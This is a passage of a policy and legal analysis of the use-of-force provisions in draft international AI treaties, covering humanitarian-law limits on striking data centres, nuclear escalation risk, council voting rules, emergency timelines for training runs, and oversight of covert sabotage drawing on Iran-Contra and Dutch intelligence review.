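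Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives. An object qualifies only if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A data centre that runs an army's targeting software would normally qualify, but one that serves only shops and hospitals would not. The United States takes a broader view than most governments and accepts some targets that merely sustain an enemy's ability to fight.

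Many data centres do both military and civilian work. Iran said it had targeted Amazon's infrastructure, and the US military uses AWS, but the reports of the attacks don't establish whether the damaged buildings were used for military work. Amazon's Pentagon contracts for work elsewhere would not have made the buildings lawful targets if they weren't. Even if the buildings were used for military work, Iran had to weigh the military advantage of hitting them against the harm to everyone else who relied on them.

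An ASI project does not fit the definition well. If a government is building ASI as a weapon, an attacker can argue that the data centre already qualifies because its purpose is military. But the drafters mostly fear an accident, and a company that trains a dangerous model to sell office software contributes nothing to military action. On the ordinary reading of Article 52, its data centre is a civilian object and nobody may bomb it, however dangerous the model is. Article XII of the AI drafts permits force against such a company without mentioning this problem.

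The researchers have even stronger protection. Under Article 51, civilians are immune from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and writing training code in an office would not normally count as that. Israel killed at least ten nuclear scientists in June 2025, so the drafters shouldn't assume that an enforcing state would spare AI researchers.

Sabotage is harder to classify. These rules govern "attacks", which the protocol defines as acts of violence. Most lawyers would count a cyber operation that starts a fire or wrecks machinery as an attack. They disagree about one that only deletes or corrupts data, because many don't regard data as an object the law protects. The AI treaty could avoid the dispute by applying the same protections to all sabotage that may harm civilians.

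### Limits on civilian harm

An attacker with a lawful target must still follow rules on how to attack it. The drafts are much weaker on this than the protocol.

| Matter | Additional Protocol I | Article XII of the AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Military objectives only | AI hardware, and facilities or assets that directly enable AI development |
| Checking the target | Do everything feasible to verify it | Have credible evidence of an ASI project |
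| Civilian harm | Must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected | Minimise wherever practical, subject to mission requirements |
| Change of circumstances | Cancel or suspend if the target proves not to be military or the harm would be excessive | No rule |
| Warning | Effective warning before attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | No rule, and the public statement may come afterwards |
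| Choice between similar targets | Choose the one that endangers civilians least | No rule |
| The defender's duties | Keep civilians away from military objectives as far as feasible | No rule |

The drafters' phrase "wherever practical" is close to the protocol's "feasible", which many governments take to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. The bigger difference is that under the protocol, an attacker must call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive, even after taking every feasible precaution.

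The drafts go further than the protocol in one respect, because they tell states to minimise harm to "essential services". The protocol's test of excessive harm counts deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, so it is unclear how much weight an attacker must give to a week without banking if nobody is hurt. The attacks on AWS show why the drafters should keep the term "essential services" and define it to include at least payments, hospitals, emergency calls and electricity.

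The duty to warn would hamper an enforcing state less than one might expect, because technicians could not remove thousands of servers in a few hours. They could copy the model, but a competent violator would have done that already. A short warning would let the night staff leave, but it could also let the target move air defences into place, so an attacker might still refuse to warn a well-armed state.

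The AI treaty should rule out attacks on nuclear power stations altogether, since an attacker can cut the cable to the data centre instead. The September draft counts power equipment as AI hardware, and some AI companies now buy electricity from nuclear power stations. Article 56 of the protocol forbids an attack on a nuclear power station, even one that is a military objective, if the attack may release dangerous forces and so cause severe civilian losses. But it makes an exception for a station that gives regular, significant and direct support to military operations, if an attack is the only feasible way to end that support.

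Some people will object that all these rules are too strict when the alternative is human extinction. If the drafters want an exception for a project that is almost complete, they should write that exception and its conditions openly, because the current, weaker wording applies to every strike, including one on a company that has barely passed 10^24 FLOP.

### Escalation between nuclear-armed states

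States have mostly attacked nuclear programmes whose owners couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's programme in the early 1960s but decided against it. An AI treaty would have to deal with potential violators that already have nuclear weapons, including the two countries most able to build ASI.

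Fear of retaliation might not deter an attacker. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, examined cases from 1941 to 2000 in which states attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another state's nuclear facilities. It found no evidence that expected retaliation or condemnation deters such attacks. States attacked when they thought the other government might use nuclear weapons or otherwise behave aggressively, and they accepted serious consequences to do so. A government that believed a rival was about to cause human extinction would have an even stronger motive. The finding is less certain for nuclear-armed targets, whose retaliation could be far worse than anything in these cases.

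A limited strike could lead to nuclear war. The target can't tell from radar whether an approaching missile carries a conventional or a nuclear warhead, or whether it is heading for a data centre or a command post nearby. If the data centre also handles military communications, its loss could look like the start of an attack on the target's nuclear forces. A cyberattack carries a similar danger, because the target may not know whether an intruder in a military network is there to sabotage a training run or to blind the early-warning system. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the country's sovereignty, and Russia would decide for itself whether an attack did so.

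Escalation isn't inevitable. In May 2025 India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons, struck each other's air bases with missiles and drones, and agreed to stop after four days. But each could see roughly what the other was trying to do. A country whose ASI project was destroyed might think the attacker was trying to dominate it permanently, especially if the attacker went on developing AI itself.

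Suppose, for illustration, that a strike has a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill 500 million people. The expected death toll is 25 million, or about 0.3% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the strike would be expected to save more lives than it took if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points.

Even for someone who thinks ASI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, whether a strike passes this test depends on how much that particular strike would reduce the danger. The reduction might be close to zero if the strike delayed one project by three months while others continued, but it could be several percentage points if the strike saved a treaty that would otherwise collapse. People may therefore agree about how dangerous ASI is but disagree about bombing a nuclear-armed state's data centre because they expect different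 things to happen afterwards.

Strikes on weaker states could, over time, lead more states to seek nuclear weapons. The Soufan Center (2025) warned that the American attack on Iran could become a precedent for nuclear-armed powers to justify preventive strikes, and could lead American partners to reconsider nuclear weapons of their own. Article XII could have the same effect, because if only states without nuclear weapons had to fear a strike on their data centres, some would see a reason to acquire such weapons.

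A state that strikes a nuclear power can reduce the danger a little by telling the target, as the attack begins, that the weapons are conventional, which site they will hit and when the operation will end. It should do this through a direct line that both governments have already tested. The drafts' public statement covers some of this but may come too late.

It would be safer to agree in advance on a way to disable chips without attacking anyone. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install mutual kill switches, so that either could permanently shut off the other's clusters. They also suggest building chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing the chips' licences. They left both ideas out of the draft, preferring minimal deterrence. A hacker who gained control of the switches could shut down a country's AI services, and a violator might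 learn to bypass the licence locks. Neither method would work on chips made in secret. But if an accusation turns out to be false, the other side can renew an expired licence the next day.

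## Deciding who authorises an action, and how fast

Under both drafts, any party can take a Protective Action without a vote, and the Executive Council reviews it later. A final treaty could instead require the Council's approval in advance. Whether that would be wise depends on who sits on the Council, how they vote, and whether they can decide before the violator finishes.

### A council of fifteen and a council of two

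The council in the September draft has the same make-up as the UN Security Council. The five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) each have a seat, and the Conference of the Parties elects ten others for two-year terms. No member has a veto, unlike on the Security Council.

Under Article III of the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draft treaty, members try to reach consensus for 24 hours, then decide by a majority of those "present and voting". At the quorum of ten, six votes could be enough to recommend bombing a data centre. If abstentions don't count as votes, as in the UN General Assembly, four could be enough, since a motion would pass by four to two if four members abstained. The ten elected members also form a quorum on their own, so they could decide with no permanent member present. Oddly, the draft requires a larger majority, two-thirds, to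 appoint or dismiss the head of the technical body.

The Security Council needs nine votes out of 15 to order sanctions or authorise force. Any permanent member can veto the decision, even when the measures target that member.

Two Security Council votes in September 2025 suggest how the great powers might fare without a veto. On the 18th, 14 of the 15 members voted for a resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, and the United States vetoed it. On the 26th, China and Russia tried to extend Iran's relief from sanctions and won only four votes, including their own. In the council proposed in the September draft, each side would have lost once in nine days. Neither vote was about AI, and the elected members change every year, but officials in Washington and Beijing would look at results like these before giving up the veto.

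The November draft avoids the problem by requiring consensus, at first between the United States and China. If they disagree, the Council does nothing. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer governments must approve each change. The Council can invite other parties to its debates and show them sensitive information, but they have no vote. Scher and colleagues say the Council emulates the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the IAEA board has 35 members and normally decides by majority.

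Consensus works tolerably well when the suspect is a third country. Two governments can confer within hours, and neither can commit the other to an attack it opposes. But consensus fails when the United States accuses China, or the reverse, because the accused state will block any action if it votes, and the accuser decides alone if it doesn't. No voting rule solves this for a council of two, so the only remedy left would be unilateral action by one nuclear power against another. The Council needs members from other countries for this case, even if the two founders keep their vetoes on everything else.

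Other countries have a further reason to want seats on the Council. Under Article XIV of the November draft, the Council must send a proposed amendment to all parties and explain it, but the amendment takes effect once the Council agrees, without the parties' approval. The United States and China could therefore loosen Article XII's conditions for using force after everyone else had signed. A country that accepted the original conditions would hardly have consented to looser ones, so the drafters should make changes to Article XII binding only on the states that accept them.

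### The Baruch Plan

At the start of the nuclear age, the United States tried to abolish the UN Security Council veto over punishment for nuclear violations. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. His speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists violations that deserve "immediate and certain" penalties, including making an illegal bomb, seizing one of the authority's plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the plan, no permanent member of the Council would have been able to use its veto to protect a violator.

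Baruch's reason was breakout time. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the delegates. He thought a country starting from nothing would need several years to build a bomb, but a country that seized an existing plant might need only 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

However, a council can meet many times in twelve months. Baruch's estimate is a good argument against a veto, which can block a decision forever, but a much weaker one against holding a vote. People who want AI treaties to allow unilateral force often treat these as the same argument.

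The plan went badly from the beginning. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates praised the speech in public and called the veto clause "unrealistic" in private. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith. Only the United States had atomic weapons at that time.

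Gromyko rejected the American plan outright on 24 July. The new authority would have decided by majority vote, and the United States clearly had the majority, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021). The commission's own vote supports this. It approved a report containing the veto ban by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). Gromyko complained that the plan violated the UN Charter. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union kept its veto, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* calls it a dead letter by early 1947.

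The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about more than the veto. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up any bombs, while the Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*. So the plan might have failed even with a veto. But the Soviet Union still had good reason to object to majority voting, because a state that expects to lose most votes will see it as rule by its rivals. An AI council might have a better chance, since the United States couldn't count on a majority as it could in 1946 and both powers would be taking a risk.

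Baruch wanted a group of states to decide on punishment, with no member able to veto it. Article XII instead prevents a veto by not requiring a vote.

A council that could order force by majority vote would also face a legal difficulty. *Enforcing Nuclear Disarmament* (Koplow, 2016) considers a treaty that abolishes nuclear weapons and lets a new "veto-proof body" use military sanctions. Koplow thinks the UN Charter was designed to prevent this kind of workaround, since Article 103 puts the Charter above other treaties. A majority in the September draft's council could therefore give an attacker political support, but the attack would still need a legal basis in the Charter or the target's consent.

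### Sanctions that return unless someone stops them

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran kept the Security Council veto but let enforcers use it to restore sanctions. Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, lifted UN sanctions on Iran but included a "snapback" procedure (UN News 2025, para. 11). Any party to the deal could notify the Council of a significant breach. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and if the resolution failed, they returned automatically.

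Iran's friends on the UN Security Council could not veto the return of sanctions, because the sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution to stop them. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution.

France, Germany and Britain triggered snapback in late August 2025. On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution to continue sanctions relief for Iran, put forward by South Korea as the Council's president. It needed nine votes (Amiri, 2025, *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran 'snapback' sanctions*) and got four (United Nations, *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK*). A week later China and Russia asked for six more months of relief. The result was the same, with four in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). Neither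 defeat required a veto, and the sanctions returned that weekend.

Russia claimed that there were "no legal or political or procedural reasons" to use the snapback mechanism, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China have since refused to recognise the restored sanctions. Snapback can restore sanctions over a great power's objection, but it can't make that power apply them. The Council had also argued in 2020 over who could use snapback, when the United States tried to trigger it two years after leaving the deal and most members replied that it no longer had the right.

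An AI treaty could use the same mechanism for sanctions and for a halt to chip sales. The parties would agree on the measures in advance. If a party reported a breach and the technical body confirmed the facts, the measures would start after a fixed period unless the Council voted to stop them. The treaty would have to specify that only current parties could trigger the measures. The fixed period should be shorter than 30 days, because 1,000 H100s can exceed the main training limit in that time.

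Force should not start automatically, because a bombed building can't be restored the next day the way mistaken sanctions can be lifted. And if the Council had vetoes, a state that had made a false accusation could veto the others' attempt to call off the attack.

| | Votes needed for coercive measures | Can one great power block them? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15, with no permanent member against | Yes |
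| Baruch Plan | Majority, with no veto over punishment | No |
| Snapback in resolution 2231 | None, since sanctions return unless the Council votes to continue the relief | No |
| September draft | Majority, which could be as few as 6 of 15 | No |
| November draft | Consensus | Yes, the United States or China |

### Whether one state's judgement is enough

The main reason to require approval first is that several governments are less likely to all make a mistake than one is to make it alone. Suppose five states could strike a distant data centre. Each has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that an innocent site is building ASI, and a 70% chance of recognising a guilty one. If they judge independently, the chances of striking an innocent site and of missing a guilty one depend heavily on how many states have to agree.

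| Who must agree to an attack | Chance of attacking the innocent site | Chance of acting against the guilty site |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 23% | Over 99% |
| Any three of the five | 0.1% | 84% |
| Two particular states, both of them | 0.25% | 49% |

Philosophers call the problem in the first row the unilateralist's curse. When any government may act alone, the most alarmed one decides for everyone, and it is more likely than the others to be wrong. Requiring three governments to agree prevents nearly all mistaken attacks, but they then miss about one in six sites that violate the treaty. If both the United States and China have to agree, they miss about half of these sites.

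Real governments are less independent than this. If all five rely on the same informant, the extra votes add nothing. Governments also vote for their friends and against their rivals, whatever the evidence, and the accused state will always vote no if it can. So the treaty should exclude the accused from the vote and require a majority of all the remaining members, not just of those who turn up. For military force, it could require ten of the September council's 15 votes, the same two-thirds of the full council that would be needed to dismiss the head of the technical body.

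Small states might prefer to give the decision to the whole membership, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for sanctions. Under its article on *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, the Executive Council first asks the violator to put matters right within a set time, and the conference of all members can act if the violator doesn't. The September draft's Conference of the Parties could do the same, but it may meet only once a year and needs half of all the parties for a quorum, so it is better suited to sanctioning a slow offender than to handling a crisis.

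Prior approval also deprives the attacker of surprise, which is a serious objection to holding a vote on a strike. The target or one of its allies may sit on the Council, or hear of the meeting from someone who does. The target couldn't move a data centre before the vote, but it could ready its air defences and copy the model if it hadn't already copied it.

The objection that councils are slow is weaker. On 25 June 1950, the day North Korea invaded the South, the Security Council demanded that it withdraw, and two days later it recommended that UN members help repel the attack. It could do this because the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings. In 1990 the Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, but took almost four months to authorise force. A council can vote within a day or two if its members want to and nobody can veto the result. When it takes months,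 the members usually disagree or are still trying other measures.

### How long a violator needs

A vote is useful only if the Council can hold it before the violator finishes training. In a large training run, an H100 might perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40% of its rated speed. The earlier examples assumed 50%, so the times here are about a quarter longer. The table compares a run that just reaches the treaty's main ceiling, 10^24 FLOP, with one 500 times as large, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is roughly the size of the biggest runs of 2025.

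| H100s | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | About 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 2 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 14 days |

A violator could be faster than the table shows. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would reach the ceiling in two years. They assume the chips use 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles their rated speed, and achieve half of that rated speed. On those assumptions, every time in the table falls by about 60%, so the 145-day run takes about 58 days.

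For comparison, the timetable below shows how long the treaty's own procedure takes. It allows 24 hours for each vote, which is the time the September draft gives the Council to seek consensus (the November draft sets no deadline). Neither draft limits the length of an inspection, so the timetable uses the 84-hour limit from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Step | Time allowed | Total so far |
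|---|---|---|
| The suspect explains itself | 5 days | 5 days |
| The Council votes on an inspection | 1 day | 6 days |
| The suspect opens the site | 1 day | 7 days |
| Inspectors examine it | 3.5 days | 10.5 days |
| The Council votes on a response | 1 day | 11.5 days |

About 2,500 H100s would reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in 11.5 days, so any larger cluster could break the limit before the Council's final vote. A state that had to stop every breach in advance could almost never wait for the procedure to finish. But 11.5 days is only 8% of the time that 100,000 chips need for the larger run. If that run is the danger, the suspect can use all the time it is allowed, the inspectors can finish their work, and the Council still has more than four months before the run ends.

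### Which run counts as an emergency

Article XII lets states skip the milder steps in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a phrase that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses but does not define. For example, a data centre with 100,000 chips will break the main training limit in seven hours. A government that regards the breach itself as the danger can therefore call every such project an emergency, while one concerned about the larger run has 145 days to act.

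On the first reading, the exception would leave the rule with no practical effect, because it would cover every large cluster and leave out only small ones that nobody would consider bombing. It would also excuse states from waiting for evidence about the largest sites, even though satellites find these most easily and the treaty would already have inspectors there.

The drafters' reasoning favours the second reading. Scher and colleagues write that they set the ceiling below the level at which they expect AI to be dangerous, partly to leave "some breathing room". A violator who just passes the ceiling has reduced that margin but has probably not built anything dangerous. It would be strange to bomb a building within hours to prevent a model weaker than those already in use.

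But nobody knows how much computation ASI would take, and the larger figure could be much too high. Better algorithms cut the computation needed to about a third each year. If that trend continued, the 145 days would shrink to 48 after one year, 16 after two and about five after three. By then the procedure would be too slow. The treaty's restrictions on research may not stop all of this progress. A single invention can also cut the computation needed by as much as years of gradual progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. One more such invention would reduce the 145 days to 20, and two would reduce them to three.

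A violator might also have a head start, because the treaty would leave existing models in place. If one of them needed only 10% more computation to become dangerous, 100,000 chips could supply it in about two weeks.

Drafters can handle this uncertainty by writing the danger level into an annex and revising it, as they already plan to do with the training limits. Call the level *D*, the computation the violator has already done *F*, and the number of H100-equivalents it has *N*. The time left in seconds is then

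(*D* − *F*) / (4 × 10^14 × *N*).

*N* can be estimated from the building's size and power supply. *F* is harder to find out, but it has an upper limit, since the run can't have started before the chips arrived. A state that claimed an emergency would have to give its figures, and other governments could check them.

Suppose *D* is 5 × 10^26 and spies discover a run on 100,000 chips after 100 days. The violator needs another 45 days, so there is time for the whole procedure. If they discover it after 140 days, less than five days are left, which is too short for an explanation and an inspection but long enough for the Council to meet and vote. Only on the last day would a state have to choose between acting alone and letting the run finish.

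So an emergency should excuse a state only from the steps it has no time for. With less than about 12 days left, the Council could vote without an inspection if the other evidence was strong enough. With less than one day left, a state could act without a vote. Sanctions rarely change a government's mind within 145 days, so a state could reasonably skip them, or impose them while the Council considered something stronger. At present, the exception doesn't separate these steps, so a state that has no time for sanctions can skip the others without checking whether it has time for them.

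If *D* were set at the treaty ceiling, the same rule would let a state attack any cluster of more than about 29,000 chips without a vote. The choice of *D* therefore matters more than the wording of the exception, and the parties should debate it before they sign. Those who think ASI could come from a run much smaller than 5 × 10^26 will want a low figure, but they would have to accept that states will attack more sites without a vote.

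An open breakout takes less time to establish. If a government expels the inspectors and announces a huge training run, nobody has to ask for an explanation, and the Council can go straight to a vote. One day of deliberation takes up less than 1% of a 145-day run.

### A power that lapses

Another way to deal with emergencies is to let a state act at once, but only for a short time unless others agree. Both drafts already give the head of the technical body a similar power to change the treaty's limits for 30 days. Neither applies the idea to force, where it would be at least as useful.

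Officials tend to stretch such powers. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, an American president must generally end hostilities after 60 days if Congress hasn't authorised them. In 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya beyond the deadline, arguing that its limited operations were not "hostilities". The AI drafts don't forbid the head of the technical body to issue the same change again on the 31st day. An emergency clause should ban renewal without a vote and define the actions it covers by what they do, so that no state can escape it by calling an action something else.

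The rule also works only for measures that can be reversed. Suppose a state may interrupt a suspected training run for 72 hours, for example by cutting its network or power, and must notify the Council when it starts. The Council meets within a day. If it doesn't confirm the action in time, the run resumes. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, three idle days on 100,000 H100s would cost an innocent owner about $14 million. Destroying the chips would cost more than $3 billion at 2025 prices, and nobody could reverse it if the Council refused to confirm it.

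An interruption would also reduce the need for surprise, since the state could halt the run first and argue about it afterwards. Interrupting a nuclear power's run would still risk escalation, so the two governments would need to talk as soon as the interruption began. A violator with good security might also restart the run. If the run was within a day of the danger level and the interruption had failed, the treaty could let a state destroy the hardware without waiting for a vote.

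The confirmation vote has to exclude the target. In a council of two, this would leave only the attacker to confirm its own action, so this emergency power also needs the larger council.

A government that believes extinction is hours away will act regardless of the clause, but the treaty can still discourage states from acting alone without good reason. The drafters could make the promise not to retaliate cover only actions that the Council approves in advance or confirms within 72 hours. A state that skipped the vote could still claim self-defence under the UN Charter, but it would face the target and its allies without the treaty's protection.

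## Overseeing secret operations

A council can approve or confirm only the actions it knows about. This is a problem for cyber sabotage, which often works only while the target blames the damage on something else, as Iran's engineers reportedly did during Stuxnet. The drafts permit such operations but require a public statement about each one "at initiation or as soon as security permits".

### A public statement about a secret act

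The acting state decides when security permits it to publish a statement about the operation, and it may have good reasons to wait for years. The statement could reveal the software flaw or the spy that made the operation possible. An agency that hoped to use the same method again could always argue that it was too early to publish.

Only some sabotage needs this secrecy. When a state cuts the power to a data centre, the operators notice at once, so a statement that day reveals little except who did it. But a statement would end an operation that quietly corrupts a training run to make the model worse. The final text could require a statement within, say, 72 hours of obvious damage, and allow more time only where the operation depends on the target not noticing.

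Silence can also prevent a war. Israel did not acknowledge its 2007 strike on the Syrian reactor until 2018, and Syria, which denied having a reactor, did not retaliate. An immediate Israeli statement would have made it harder for Syria's government to do nothing. This is probably the best argument for letting a state delay acknowledging an operation, and it applies to air strikes too. But silence suited both governments here. If the target had nuclear weapons, silence could make escalation more likely, because the target's government might blame the wrong country.

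The Executive Council is supposed to review every Protective Action, but Article XII doesn't require a state to tell the Council about one privately. The closest requirement is that the acting state inform the technical body when it decides that the threat has abated. The November draft by Scher and colleagues gives the United States and China everything the technical body receives, so China would receive any message about sabotage of a Chinese project. The September draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies makes no exception for secret operations in the Council's reports to the Conference of the Parties.

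Article XI of the November draft expressly covers complaints about the misuse of Protective Actions. A state whose training run collapsed could therefore ask a rival whether it was responsible, and the rival would have five days to reply, but the article sets no penalty for lying. The draft's whistleblower clause might help more, because it protects public officials who report violations and forbids governments from prosecuting them. An intelligence officer who exposed an unlawful operation could probably claim this protection, though many governments would resist the clause if they thought it covered such cases.

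A state that denies an operation can hardly also claim the promise not to retaliate. To encourage honesty, the treaty text should say that the promise covers a secret operation only if the state has admitted it to a confidential reviewer.

### How the United States approves covert action

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad without the government's role being apparent or publicly acknowledged. The president must first make a written finding that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. In an emergency the president can decide without one, but someone must record the decision when it is made and turn it into a written finding within 48 hours. A finding can't authorise something that has already happened or that would break American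 law.

The president normally reports the finding to the House and Senate intelligence committees before the operation starts. In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit the report to eight people: the two parties' leaders in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each committee. The president must give these eight written reasons for the restriction and give the other committee members a general description of the finding. After 180 days, the president must give all committee members access or provide new reasons for the restriction. The president must also record which members received the finding and when.

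The committees cannot veto an operation, although Congress can refuse to pay for it. The president can start one before telling any of the committees, as long as he informs them "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay.

These rules would not cover much of the sabotage that Article XII permits. The US Code exempts "traditional" military activities, and in 2018 Congress put clandestine military operations in cyberspace in that category. US Cyber Command, the armed forces' hacking branch, would therefore normally need no finding to sabotage a foreign AI project. The Pentagon would notify the defence committees within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. An AI treaty should require states to report operations based on their effects, whichever agency carries them out.

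The 180-day check would also be too slow for AI. In the earlier example, 100,000 H100s took 145 days to complete a training run the size of the largest in 2025, so the run could finish before anyone had to justify the restriction a second time. A treaty could require a fresh justification every 30 days.

### Iran-Contra

The current rules follow a scandal in the 1980s. In October 1984 Congress cut off military aid to the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The staff of the National Security Council, a White House advisory body, kept them supplied with money from foreign governments and private donors. Meanwhile, President Ronald Reagan approved secret missile sales to Iran, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. Oliver North, the officer who ran both operations, sent some of the profits to the contras.

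The Reagan administration told Congress nothing about its missile shipments to Iran, although the law already required it to notify Congress in a "timely fashion". According to U.S. Congress' *Excerpts of the Report of Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), Reagan signed a finding, the presidential authorization for a covert operation, in December 1985 for a shipment that had already taken place. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later destroyed the finding because it would have been politically embarrassing. In 1986 the director of the CIA promised a congressional committee prior notice when an operation first supplied significant military equipment. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), he reportedly made this promise several months after Reagan had signed another finding, in January, for missiles to Iran.

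Congress's intelligence committees didn't uncover either operation. Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane in October 1986, and a Lebanese publication reported the arms sales the next month, more than nine months after the January finding.

North and Poindexter said they had feared leaks. But North also testified that the press in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Nicaragua knew about the contra operation, and Iran obviously knew it was buying missiles. The U.S. Congress report concludes that the staff actually feared the outrage that disclosure would cause at home. Eight Republicans on the investigating committees dissented. They saw mistakes of judgement rather than a general contempt for the law, and wanted fewer members of Congress to receive secrets. Both sides had a point about leaks, since the risk was real but officials also used it as an excuse. They could use the same excuse to delay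 disclosure under a rule that required it only "as soon as security permits".

Secrecy also hampered the trials. The Independent Counsel, who led the criminal investigation, had to drop the main conspiracy charge because the Reagan administration refused to declassify information that North needed for his defence. A case against a CIA officer collapsed for the same reason. Eleven people were convicted, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994), although North and Poindexter won their appeals. President George H. W. Bush later pardoned several others, including two who had not yet stood trial.

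The committees recommended changes in 1987, and Congress adopted many of them in 1991.

| Recommendation in 1987 | Present law |
|---|---|
| A written finding before the action, or within 48 hours in an emergency | Adopted |
| Notice to Congress before the action, or within 48 hours in rare cases | Prior notice is normal, but the exception still requires only "timely" notice |
| Congress learns which outsiders take part | The finding must specify whether outsiders will take part, but need not name them |
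| A request to a foreign government to act counts as covert action | Not in the definition |
| A finding lapses after a year unless the president renews it | Not in the rules on findings |
| A finding cannot override a statute | Adopted |

Bush blocked the first version of the reform in 1990, mainly because of its provision on requests to foreign governments. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Authorizing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 1991* (1991) reports that he thought the provision might discourage other governments from discussing sensitive projects with the United States at all. He also objected to the committees' explanation of "timely". An AI treaty would meet the same objection to covering requests, but it must cover them, because otherwise a state could avoid review by asking an ally or a private company to do the sabotage.

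### Approval beforehand in the Netherlands

Dutch intelligence services need independent approval before they use their most intrusive powers, such as hacking. A minister first authorises the request. A board called the TIB, consisting of two members with long judicial experience and a technical expert, then decides whether the authorisation was lawful. If the board finds that it wasn't, the service may not go ahead. The board asks whether the operation is necessary, proportionate and narrowly targeted, whether a less intrusive method would work, and whether the request meets the formal requirements. Approval usually lasts three months.

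In 2025 the board judged 4,615 requests and rejected 206 of them, or 4.5%. It decided about 96% of all requests within a week of the minister's decision. The board later approved nearly 70% of the rejected requests after the services changed them, but it never approved about 60. The low rejection rate could mean that the board is too lenient, or that the services have learned not to ask for what it would refuse.

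Individual decisions are better evidence that the board matters. DutchNews (2019) reported that the board had refused a plan to hack data on millions of a company's customers, because the harm was disproportionate and the service hadn't justified the plan. In 2025 the board rejected a military hacking request that left out known technical risks. A reviewer of AI sabotage would also need to ask about technical risks, since malicious software can spread as Stuxnet did.

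In urgent cases a minister can give oral permission and the service can start at once. The service must then send the full request to the board without delay, and destroy everything it has collected if the board finds the authorisation unlawful. The services used this procedure for only 2.9% of requests in 2025, and the board found that they had used it wrongly four times. Destroying the data is a reasonable remedy for spying, but for sabotage, an international version of the procedure should cover only reversible measures, like the 72-hour interruption described earlier.

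The services had complained that the 2017 law hindered them, the TIB (2025) recalled in a letter to parliament. Since July 2024, a temporary law has replaced the board's prior approval of some powers with binding supervision during and after the operation. It also lets ministers appeal. In 2025 a court upheld one appeal because the board had misunderstood what the minister had approved. The board now writes longer decisions in case of appeal, which has slowed some operations.

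Oversight has to continue after an operation begins, because approval does not guarantee that a service will behave well. *The intelligence services want more power* (2026), by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, reports that an oversight body found the services breaking the law in how they handled bulk data.

Dutch oversight also stops at the border. The TIB reports that intelligence services increasingly cooperate across countries, while their overseers hardly do. If two countries jointly sabotaged a data centre, each overseer might see only its own country's part of the operation. A common rule among intelligence services makes this worse. Scher and colleagues explain that a service may not pass on a partner's information without the partner's permission, possibly even to an oversight body. They suggest that an AI treaty might borrow such practices to protect secrets. The treaty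 would then need an exception for whoever reviews secret operations, or a state could withhold its own evidence by attributing it to an ally.

### What an international body could borrow

An AI treaty could adapt four safeguards from these national systems: confidential notice to a small panel, a sealed record, a named official and a list of forbidden targets. Neither draft contains them, and the designs below are the author's suggestions.

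Before beginning secret sabotage, a state would notify a panel of three people, such as two judges and a technical expert. It would tell them the target, the evidence, the expected effects and an end date. For destructive sabotage, the panel's approval would replace the Council's vote, but notice alone might be enough for a brief interruption.

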